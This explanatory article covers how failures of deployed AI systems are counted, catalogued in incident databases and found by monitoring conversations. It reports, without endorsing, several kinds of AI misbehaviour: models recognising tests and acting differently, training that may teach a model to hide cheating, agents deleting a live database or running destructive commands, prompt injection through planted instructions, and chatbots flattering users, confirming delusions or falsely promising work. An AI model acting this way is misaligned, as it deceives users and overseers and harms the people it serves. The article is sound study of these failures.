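# How Newly Deployed AI Systems Fail: What Is Known, and When It Justifies Restricting Their Use

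## What counts as a failure, and what would good evidence of one look like?

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images or computer code in response to a request. The most familiar kind are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A growing number of products are agents, which can also use tools to run code, send messages or change files. Developers test these systems before release. But in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that most of this testing happens in controlled environments that leave out much of real use, and that a model can give different outputs to the same input. So some failures appear only after the public starts using the system. The developer, a business customer or a regulator may then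 have to decide whether to restrict it, using whatever reports of failure exist by then.

### The basic terms

In an invented case, a retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers and pay refunds. In three months the agent pays 320,000 refunds, and 320 of them go to the wrong account. Paying the wrong account is a failure mode, a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. Exposure is the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred, here 320,000 refunds. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure, here one in 1,000. If the retailer's staff notice and record 40 of the 320 failures, the detection probability is 40/320, or 12.5%.

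The failure rate depends heavily on the unit of exposure. If the agent also held 3.2 million conversations, most of which never touched a refund, the same 320 failures come to one in 10,000 conversations. Both rates are correct, but a company could quote the second to make its agent look more reliable. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, which favours counting refunds. It also recommends stating the whole question in one sentence before counting anything. For the retailer, the question might be, "Among refunds that the agent pays, how many go to the wrong account per quarter?"

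An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts financial loss as harm to property, so a customer whose £200 went to a stranger has suffered an incident. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly have led to harm but is not known to have done so. If a clerk spots a wrong account number and stops the payment, the error is a hazard. A setting that lets the agent pay without checking the account holder's name is also a hazard, even if it has not yet led to a mistake.

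Other bodies draw these lines differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, counts a near harm as an incident. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers some cases of a model deceiving its own developer even if nobody is harmed. "Hazard" can also be applied broadly. In December 2025 the OECD's automated news monitor classified *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* as a hazard, although the story was about a company's warning over models it had not yet released, and nothing had gone wrong.

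It can also be unclear how many failures to count. If one faulty line of code misdirected all 320 refunds, that could be one incident or 320, and Sidhu and colleagues list this question as unsettled. The count has to be 320 when calculating a failure rate, because exposure is measured in single refunds, but it is one when deciding how many things need fixing.

### Four settings

Evidence about the refund agent could come from four settings. Public use is any use of a released product by people outside the developer, including the retailer's customers. Internal use is by the developer's own staff, who sometimes give the model much wider access to code and company systems than a customer would. In training, the developer is still adjusting the model by rewarding some outputs over others. In testing, evaluators give the model tasks, many of them designed to provoke a failure.

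Suppose testers give the agent two customers with the same name, and it pays the wrong one 30 times in 100. They have shown that the failure mode is real, but they have learned almost nothing about how often it would occur in the shop, because they chose the case for its difficulty and few customers share a name. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, gives unrepresentative prompts as one reason why ordinary tests are a poor guide to frequency. It adds that test suites miss many of the ways people use a model, and that models can often tell a test from real use.

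On that last point, they showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. The copy labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on format, such as exam-style questions. Being able to tell the two apart when asked is different from acting on the difference unprompted. Explicit reasoning about being evaluated appeared in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples from tests for scheming and cheating, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Such reasoning was much rarer than the first result might suggest, but still well over fifty times as common in those tests as in real conversations.

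An evaluator also cannot correct for this by lowering every score a little, because the error can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Some of the problem may be permanent. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares test scenarios with the institute's own everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It notes that many of the risks being tested arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models, so the task alone could reasonably make a model suspect a test.

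Failures in a developer's internal use happen during real work rather than in an artificial scenario, but that work can differ from what the retailer uses the model for. A coding agent at a developer may make hundreds of tool calls in one job, many of which depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated their own company's internal coding work separately from ChatGPT for this sort of reason. If such an agent deletes a colleague's files, the retailer learns something about how the model tends to behave, but whether the refund agent could do anything similar depends on what the retailer has connected it to.

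A failure observed during training may not occur in the released model, because the model is still changing and the developer may train the failure away. Training may also teach the model to conceal the failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. A failure that disappears late in training may therefore have been either removed or hidden.

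Across all four settings, evidence that a failure mode exists generalizes better than evidence of how common it is. A single misdirected refund in a test is a good reason to look for others in the shop, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are.

### From event to public record

Several people each have to take a step before a failure is publicly recorded. The table shows how many of the 320 wrong refunds would be left after each step if half of the remaining cases dropped out each time.

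| Step | In the refund case | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | The agent pays the wrong account | 320 |
| Someone notices | A customer complains, or an accountant finds a mismatch | 160 |
| Someone attributes it to the AI | The retailer traces the error to the agent and rules out a clerk or the bank | 80 |
| Someone records it | Staff write it down and keep the note | 40 |
| Someone discloses it | The retailer, the customer or a journalist makes it public | 20 |
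| A cataloguer classifies it | An incident database finds the report and accepts it under its definition | 10 |

Ten of 320 is about 3%, which is what remains after halving five times. The halves are only an illustration, and nobody knows the true shares. But a low share at just one step is enough to leave very few cases in the catalogue. If the retailer discloses one recorded case in ten instead of one in two, and the other shares stay the same, two cases reach the catalogue instead of ten.

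Mengesha and colleagues describe much the same funnel and stress that the biases at each stage also multiply. Reporting bias is the difference between the failures that get recorded and those that happen, and it changes the mix of cases as well as their number. For example, a customer who is missing £2,000 will keep phoning until someone finds out why, while one who is missing £4 may never check. They say public databases favour harm that is sudden, dramatic, clearly caused by AI and suffered by English-speaking individuals with the means to complain. Slow or diffuse harm, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes, tends to be left out.

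Epidemiologists have dealt with underreporting for decades. In the United States, people seek medical care for an estimated 22% of foodborne illnesses, and fewer than 5% of illnesses lead to a laboratory specimen, according to *Relevance of social and structural determinants of health*, a review of food safety. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* reports that 35% of people with bloody diarrhoea sought care, and 36% of those gave a stool sample; for milder cases the figures were 18% and 19%. Multiplying the two rates shows that severe cases were nearly four times as likely to lead to a sample, at about 13% compared with 3%. The researchers could correct for this because they had general-population surveys of how many people fell ill and did not seek care. Mengesha and colleagues have no such correction for AI failures, and treat a database count as a minimum.

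Better software would help with noticing failures, though probably less than one might hope. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. "Incident" here is the engineer's broader term for a fault in the service, and the figure covers only faults that people or monitors caught.

A case that passes every step can still be poor evidence of why the failure happened. Ezell and colleagues argue that an investigator of an agent's failure needs the activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. In one of their examples, a customer-support agent looks up a customer's order history through another program. When that program limits the number of requests, the lookup fails and the agent gives generic advice instead. A wrong refund could have a similar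 cause. A news story would report the wrong refund, but the log might show that the account lookup had timed out and the agent had guessed. The remedy in that case is to block payment after a failed lookup, and retraining the model might not help. Public databases rarely hold such details, because companies share them voluntarily, if at all.

### What a decision-maker wants to know

Anyone deciding whether to restrict the refund agent wants to know which failures occur, how often, how severe they are, and whether any of this is changing. A list of incidents alone is useful mainly for showing which failures occur. Ten well-documented wrong refunds prove that the agent can pay the wrong account, but the absence of some other failure from the list is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The list also gives some idea of severity. The worst recorded case shows how bad a failure can be, though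 the average recorded loss probably overstates the typical one, since large losses are more likely to be recorded. The list can't be used to work out how often failures occur, because it omits both the number of refunds the agent handled and the share of failures that went unrecorded.

Change over time is where readers of such lists are most easily misled. The number of recorded cases is a product:

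recorded cases = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure reaches the record

Say that in the next quarter the retailer's business triples to 960,000 refunds, while an improved agent errs half as often. That makes 480 failures. Say also that the press has taken an interest, so that every case the retailer records now becomes public, where before only half did. The chance of reaching the catalogue doubles to one in 16, and the list grows from 10 cases to 30. It has tripled while the agent has become twice as reliable. (The number of wronged customers has also risen by half, which a regulator may care about more than the rate.)

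Mengesha and colleagues examine a real case, conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that chatbots encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of support-seeking conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from roughly 60% to 33%. The fall deserves some caution because the calculation takes OpenAI's own published grading of ChatGPT's responses and applies it to every other chatbot. When they allowed for rough uncertainty in the estimates, 59% of their simulated outcomes showed the failure rate falling as use grew, 10% showed it rising, and the rest were too close to call.

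Good evidence of a failure rate needs a count of failures, the amount of use measured in the same units, and an estimate of the probability that a failure is detected. It also needs a stable rule for what counts as a failure. If a customer with two accounts asks for a refund "to my account" and the agent picks the one she no longer uses, a grader (the model or person who labels outputs) could reasonably label this a failure or not. Williams and colleagues froze their graders' instructions before comparing forecasts with real use, so that a change in the labelling could not be mistaken for a change in the model.

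### Why new systems are harder

All of this assumes that there is one system to gather evidence about, but with new AI products that often holds for only a few months. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and by January 2026 it was planning to remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records. Models can last longer for businesses that build on them directly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives January 2027 as the retirement date for the November 2025 version of Claude Opus 4.5, but that is still only about 14 months, and the notice period was 60 days.

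A product often keeps its name while the models behind it change. GitHub (2026) announced in July that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop several models on 1 September, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Individual subscribers on annual plans would keep Claude Sonnet 4.6, which other customers would lose. A report that "Copilot" had deleted someone's files that autumn would not be enough to identify which model did it.

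Behaviour can also change without a new model name. Ezell and colleagues recount how an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made it excessively flattering. The next month, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Smaller shifts seem to be routine. Across the kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked in ChatGPT, the median variation within one model's time in service was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may account for part of that variation, but they make a failure rate hard to measure just as changes to the model do.

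The retailer has to process many refunds to detect rare failures, which takes time. But if the supplier replaces the model at the end of the quarter, the 320,000 refunds already processed are evidence about the new agent only to the extent that it behaves like the old one. The retailer cannot check whether it does unless each record of a wrong refund includes the model version, the system prompt and the date.

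## What do public incident databases show, and what can they not show?

The retailer's own logs might record which model paid the wrong account and when, but outsiders rarely see such logs. Journalists and regulators who want to know how AI systems fail usually start with a public incident database, which compiles entries from news stories, court papers and security reports. Four main databases cover AI systems in general, and a fifth, published in September 2026, covers only agents. They count different things, so readers can't check one database's total against another's.

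### How the catalogues are built

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and a human editor decides whether it describes a new event or one already in the database. Each event gets one ID number, however many reports describe it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether a system is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They do not investigate whether the allegation is true, which is why so many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

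Some of the guide's smaller rules strongly affect which events the database includes. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, the event qualifies, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't. A false chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually not an incident either. So a court case invented by a chatbot tends to enter the database when a lawyer cites it in a filing and a judge notices, but not when it appears only in a student's private chat.

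Entries also vary widely in scale, but each adds one to the total. Incident 1585 is about Discord's automated moderation wrongly banning more than 8,000 users, while Incident 1542 is about an agent that tried to delete one person's emails.

The OECD's monitor uses software at nearly every step. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles, and if these labels differ, the monitor uses the most common one. Another model writes the summary and looks for duplicates among the ten most similar existing entries. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, and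 the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. The monitor may therefore count a failure twice if a later lawsuit brings it back into the news.

Entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* are uneven. On 12 September 2026 it logged two separate hazards for what look like the same statements by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about slowing AI development. In early December it listed Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot as a hazard, along with a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had set up to prepare for AI threats to encryption. It classed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although the OECD's definition requires actual harm and bank staff and police had stopped the 81-year-old target from losing any money. These examples don't give an error rate, but they show that the headline total includes much that engineers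 would not call a failure.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is also hand-curated. Its entries can be controversies as well as incidents and can involve ordinary algorithms, as Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry*.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker relabels the AIID's records instead of collecting its own. Arcola AI built and runs the language-model pipeline that sorts them by cause, type of risk, severity and the system's purpose. MIT reports that the labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and advises readers to treat any trend as only indicative. The tracker can't independently confirm a trend found in the AIID, because both use the same records.

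| Catalogue | What one entry is | Who classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An event involving alleged harm or near harm | Human editors |
| OECD monitor | A group of news articles about an incident or hazard | Language models |
| AIAAIC | An incident or a controversy | Human curators |
| MIT tracker | An AIID incident with new labels | A language model |

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much these choices matter. The study pooled the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor in September 2026, screened the OECD entries for actual harm to which an AI system had contributed, and merged records of the same event. The AIID and AIAAIC together yielded 2,872 incidents since 2016, and the OECD monitor added another 6,129. The monitor's website showed about 17,629 entries at around that time. Some of the entries that were not added duplicated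 AIID or AIAAIC incidents, but a large share were probably hazards, where no harm had occurred, or repeats of events already in the monitor.

### Why the counts rise

The catalogues are growing quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 362 AIID incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. It also reports that the OECD monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. AIID editors added 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, bringing the incident numbering to 1618. The OECD's total of incidents and hazards rose from about 17,629 in mid-September to about 19,672 in early December, or roughly 25 a day.

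As with the refund agent, the list can grow without any rise in the failure rate, simply because people use AI more.

Editors also keep adding old events. Atherton (2026) explains in the August *AI Incident Roundup* that many of the 148 entries came from working through older reporting. Only about a third of the first 122 have an incident date within the three months in question. One involves a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021, and another involves an alert system that underestimated an earthquake in Turkey in February 2023. These additions raise the totals for past years, so Stanford HAI's count of 233 incidents for 2024 may well be higher in the next edition.

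What the databases contain also depends on the languages and countries their editors search. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton describes similar searches of Balkan news sources and fact-checking services in the May *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The entries are useful, and the events had gone almost unnoticed abroad. But they suggest that searching any other small country this way might produce a similar cluster, and that most countries have not been searched this way. Stanford HAI notes that the AIID still leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD monitor covers many languages, but it can only find what news outlets have published.

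Journalists' attention also shifts over time. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some come and go. TIME reports that recorded cases of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while cases of harmful interaction with chatbots rose. A count of news stories can't show whether discrimination by AI systems declined or reporters turned to chatbots instead, and the second explanation is at least as plausible.

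The OECD partly corrects for this by comparing incidents with all AI news. It says on its website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". OECD's *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference talk from January, describes the share as stable. On either account, incidents have not grown faster than AI news in general, which makes the raw totals much less alarming. But a share of news isn't a failure rate. Its denominator includes product launches, stock offerings and new laws, so a busy month on the stock market could lower the share even if AI systems were no safer.

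The totals also mix failures of AI systems with crimes that people commit using AI. In Atherton's grouping of the 148 entries, just over half concern scams and impersonation (27), political influence (25), synthetic sexual images (12), or privacy or misuse of someone's likeness (12). Many of these involve an image or voice generator that did what its user wanted. Eleven entries concern chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks, and eleven concern agents and cybersecurity. MIT's labels show a similar pattern across the whole database, where people caused about half of all incidents intentionally and deepfake video is the most common purpose of the systems involved. Most of the growth in the total is therefore irrelevant to deciding whether to restrict a customer-service agent.

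MIT also classifies only 2% of incidents as happening before deployment. So these databases contain almost nothing about failures during training and testing, and they include failures from a developer's internal use only if someone makes those failures public.

### The Agent Incident Registry

General databases don't consistently record what an AI agent could do, how independently it acted or whether an attacker was involved, so Kumar and colleagues built a separate registry for agents. They searched 17 kinds of sources, including existing incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

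Every record needs a retrievable source and a verbatim quotation. The quotation shows that a source made a claim but does not prove the claim is true. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked all of them. The second person could see the existing labels, so the check can't measure how often two people would independently agree. The paper also discloses that its authors' employer sells security products for agents, which is a possible conflict of interest in choosing and labelling cases.

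The registry is most useful for separating actual harm from demonstrations. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, though there was no evidence that any customer had been harmed. The registry records both events but labels only the Replit case "realised harm", meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. Records without that label are closer to hazards or test results than to incidents in the OECD's sense.

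Each record also falls into one of four disclosure classes, according to how the event came to light.

| Disclosure class | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild (an attack or attempted attack seen in real use) | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure (no attacker was involved) | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure (someone reported a weakness in a released product) | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
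| Total | 487 | 184 |

Overall, 38% of records involve harm, but the share is nearly 90% among in-the-wild cases and safety failures and under 2% among disclosures and demonstrations. The overall percentage therefore mostly reflects how many records of each kind the curators found. If security researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, it would fall to 27% without agents becoming any less dangerous.

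Kumar and colleagues limit their main analysis to the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action. This excludes cases where the AI was merely the target of an attack or where a person acted on its output. Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realised harm.

The 24% share of records involving realised harm depends heavily on who publishes. A single security-research website, embracethered.com, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without that site, the share is 81 of 261, or 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources removes 170 records but only 14 of the harmful ones, which raises the share to 67 of 166, or 40%. The 40% is no more accurate than the 24%, because the remaining sources are not a random sample either. Kumar and colleagues say explicitly that the registry cannot be used to calculate failure rates.

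The same problem explains why 54% of records for fully autonomous systems involve harm, compared with 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 8% for assistants. These figures do not establish that autonomy makes agents several times more harmful. To show why, the table regroups the counts that Kumar and colleagues published. Its "field events" category combines in-the-wild cases and safety failures.

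| Autonomy shown in the event | Field events with harm | Disclosures and demonstrations with harm | All records with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| Copilot that needs approval | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 40 of 169 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Most field events involve harm at every level of autonomy, and demonstrations almost never do, but the proportion of field events varies by level. They make up 33 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems but only 7 of the 83 for assistants. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue so that every level had the same mix of disclosure classes, the original gap almost vanished. The shares involving harm were then 42% for assistants, 41% for copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous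 ones.

It is still reasonable to suspect that more autonomous agents are more dangerous, because nobody approves each step they take. But the registry can't show whether they are. Finding out would require a count of the tasks each kind of agent performed, or a comparison of similar systems that differ mainly in autonomy.

The registry is better at showing what tests leave out. InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for AI agents, pairs each of 17 tools a user might call with each of 62 attacks, which makes 1,054 cases. In each case, an attacker has planted an instruction in the material a tool returns, and the benchmark tests whether the agent obeys it. None of these cases resembles the registry's 92 safety failures, which involved no attacker. Those failures include agents running destructive commands or publishing material nobody had asked them to publish, and an agent that resisted all 1,054 attacks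 could still do either.

InjecAgent was designed to test planted instructions, so the gap is a problem only if a developer treats a good score as general evidence of safety. The figure of 92 also somewhat overstates the gap. Subtracting the registry's published subtotals shows that 44 of the 92 involve physical machines that run no generative model, which a benchmark for language-model agents would never cover. In 38, a generative agent took the action itself, and 34 of those caused harm. That is still a sizeable group of failures for a test suite to miss. Kumar and colleagues suggest covering it with tests that involve no attacker and instead vary the agent's workload, its permissions, the state of the system it works on and how it has to recover from errors.

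### Comparison with company filings

Public databases depend heavily on outsiders to notice and report failures. The companies involved usually know more but rarely share it. One reason, according to AIID founder McGregor (2026) in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, is that a plaintiff's lawyer would want to obtain a candid account of what went wrong.

US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including those from AI, and companies can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these descriptions cover the harms that actually occur. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used Claude models to sort the AI risks mentioned in the filings, and the incidents in the public databases, into the same 24 types.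 A human coder also sorted samples of both, and the results closely agreed with the models'.

The researchers could make this comparison for the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed both before and after the event. For each, they checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk and whether it disclosed it in its next filing. In one case, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, listed a matching risk both before and after the incident. In another, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, and Alphabet's filings listed no matching risk at either point.

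In half of the incidents (950), as in the Turkish case, the type of risk was absent from filings both before and after the incident. It was present both times in 845, appeared only afterwards in 99, and disappeared afterwards in seven. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, which include errors, malfunctions and security weaknesses, but in only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news ecosystem. The researchers attribute this difference to companies disclosing what could cost them money. Disinformation that harms the public at large rarely gives any one person a claim against the company.

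The 67% figure overstates how forthcoming companies are about failures. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year to see how often disclosures would match incidents by chance. Companies would have disclosed the right type of risk in advance for 54% of system failures by chance, compared with 62% in the actual data. A company that lists many kinds of AI risk will match many incidents without having anticipated any of them. For social system harms, the match rate was 29% by chance but 1% in the actual data, so the length of the lists can't explain why companies so rarely disclosed those risks.

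A filing also counted as a match if it merely mentioned the same type of risk, and almost half of the matches that human coders confirmed rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Where filings mentioned the risk both before and after the incident, 88% of the passages stayed the same or changed only in unspecific ways. An investor reading these filings would learn that AI can produce false information, but would hardly ever learn about a specific incident, because companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%).

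Coverage has improved. The share of incidents with no matching risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Much of the drop came from a few large companies listing a wider range of AI risks.

The study leaves out companies that were not registered with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what an incident had cost them, so they can't say whether the cost of an omitted risk was too small to matter to investors or whether the company should have disclosed it. They don't treat an omission as a breach of the law. The study also compares two selective records, company disclosures and incident databases built largely on media reports, so a failure that neither the company nor journalists mentioned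 is missing from both.

### What the databases are good for

Defenders of incident databases reasonably point out that estimating rates was never their main purpose. McGregor began the AIID because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes and nobody was keeping a shared record. The model was aviation, where investigators have long archived accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them. Aviation's experience also suggests that a record can be useful without yielding rates. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns users of its voluntary aviation reporting system that the reports cannot show how often problems occur, or even give a stable trend.

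A single well-documented entry can prove that a failure mode exists, no matter how many other cases go unrecorded. A published log or a company's admission is much stronger evidence than a single user's complaint. AIID editors record allegations without ruling on them, so readers have to open the attached reports to find out what kind of evidence supports an entry.

Developers can also use incident databases as a source of test cases, by recreating the situation in which a recorded failure occurred and checking whether a new agent repeats it. Kumar and colleagues are already using their registry in this way, both to suggest scenarios and to find gaps in computer-generated test suites. The biases described above matter much less for this purpose. If reporters write about deleted databases more often than about small billing errors, a developer will have too many tests of the first and too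 few of the second, but each test can still expose a real weakness.

Finally, the entries preserve details that would otherwise be scattered or lost. Someone in another country can now find the Kosovo election videos, with sources attached, because Atherton went looking for them. For agents, though, the records often lack details an engineer would want. In 390 of the 487 registry records, the source has no information on whether any safeguard worked or failed. The field for what access the agent had to its tools is marked "unknown" in all 487. A retailer reading about another company's misdirected payments could learn to test for them, but probably not whether a simple limit on the agent's permissions would have prevented them.

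## What do developers learn by monitoring real use?

Unlike incident databases, the logs of the company running an AI system record both failures and how much the system is used, so the company can estimate how often it fails. But a popular chatbot handles millions of messages a day, far more than people can read, so developers use other AI models to search them. The accuracy of the resulting failure rates depends on how accurately those models label the messages.

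### From conversations to a failure rate

Anthropic has published an unusually full account of how it searches its users' conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's tool for finding patterns across many conversations, which cost about $49 to run on 100,000 of them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the tool to look for failures in which Claude risks distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

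They began by selecting 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small, cheap model then filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. In validation, this model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so it removed roughly a tenth of them before grading.

Clio protects privacy mostly by keeping identifying details out of what analysts see. A model summarises each conversation under instructions to omit private information, the software drops any group of conversations that comes from too few accounts, and another model deletes group summaries that still identify someone. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups. Anthropic switches off some of these protections for safety investigations, where a few authorised staff may need to trace a pattern back to an account.

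A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then used written definitions to grade each remaining conversation on a scale from none to severe. Leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counted as mild distortion of reality, while confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe.

The grader's labels show how many conversations went wrong but not what those conversations have in common. To find common patterns, a model writes a short description of the behaviour in each one. Software then converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close. In one group of conversations, Claude told users that their suspicions of being stalked or watched were "CONFIRMED". Another group showed that the grader, which was supposed to find users who treated Claude as their master, had also mistakenly flagged users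 who made Claude call *them* "Master".

People also have to check a sample by hand. Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a "severe" rating counts as a match if the human chose "moderate". An overall score can also hide frequent errors in one category. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), one author labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's labels. Agreement was substantial overall, but only 35% of the conversations the model labelled "Expressing" (as opposed to asking or doing) belonged in that category.

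Manual review is slow and requires strangers to read private conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that people reading ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models see sensitive personal information. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

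The last step is to calculate how often problems occur. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Rates also differ widely between uses. Moderate or severe problems of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of the traffic. The overall rate would therefore fall if more programmers signed up, even if Claude did not improve.

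### Searching where users' mood worsens

Sharma and colleagues had to define the failure before they could count it, whereas OpenAI has tried starting from the user's reaction. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used reasoning models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated and assess whether ChatGPT had caused this. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

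In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT did not ask what the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. A grader who saw the code without the user's reply could easily have passed it, because only the reply showed that ChatGPT had misread the request.

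In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to keep working in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours, growing more frustrated, until ChatGPT admitted that it couldn't do the work at all. The grader inferred that the promises were false because later messages contradicted them.

Searching conversations where violations are twice as likely is more efficient, but it could still miss most violations. Suppose mood worsens in 5% of conversations. At double the usual rate of violations, those conversations would contain only about 10% of all violations, and a search limited to them would miss the other 90%.

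Some failures also please users. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. For example, a user may be pleased when a chatbot confirms that he is a prophet. Sheahan's graders caught some problems that users seemed not to notice, but only where something else had already lowered the mood. They found one likely romance scam, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch, because the user wanted help rewriting a plea for a gift card that described distress.

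Sheahan also tested whether better models make better graders, using real conversations and ones that people had written to provoke failures. Human experts labelled how serious each problem was. GPT-5 graded better than o3, which graded better than o1, the oldest of the three. The newer models gave severity scores (from 0 to 7) closer to the experts' and caught more of the real problems without a matching rise in false alarms. Letting a model reason for longer also helped, but less. As a further check, Sheahan grouped the findings by model and saw differences that users had already complained about, such as GPT-5's colder tone compared with GPT-4o.

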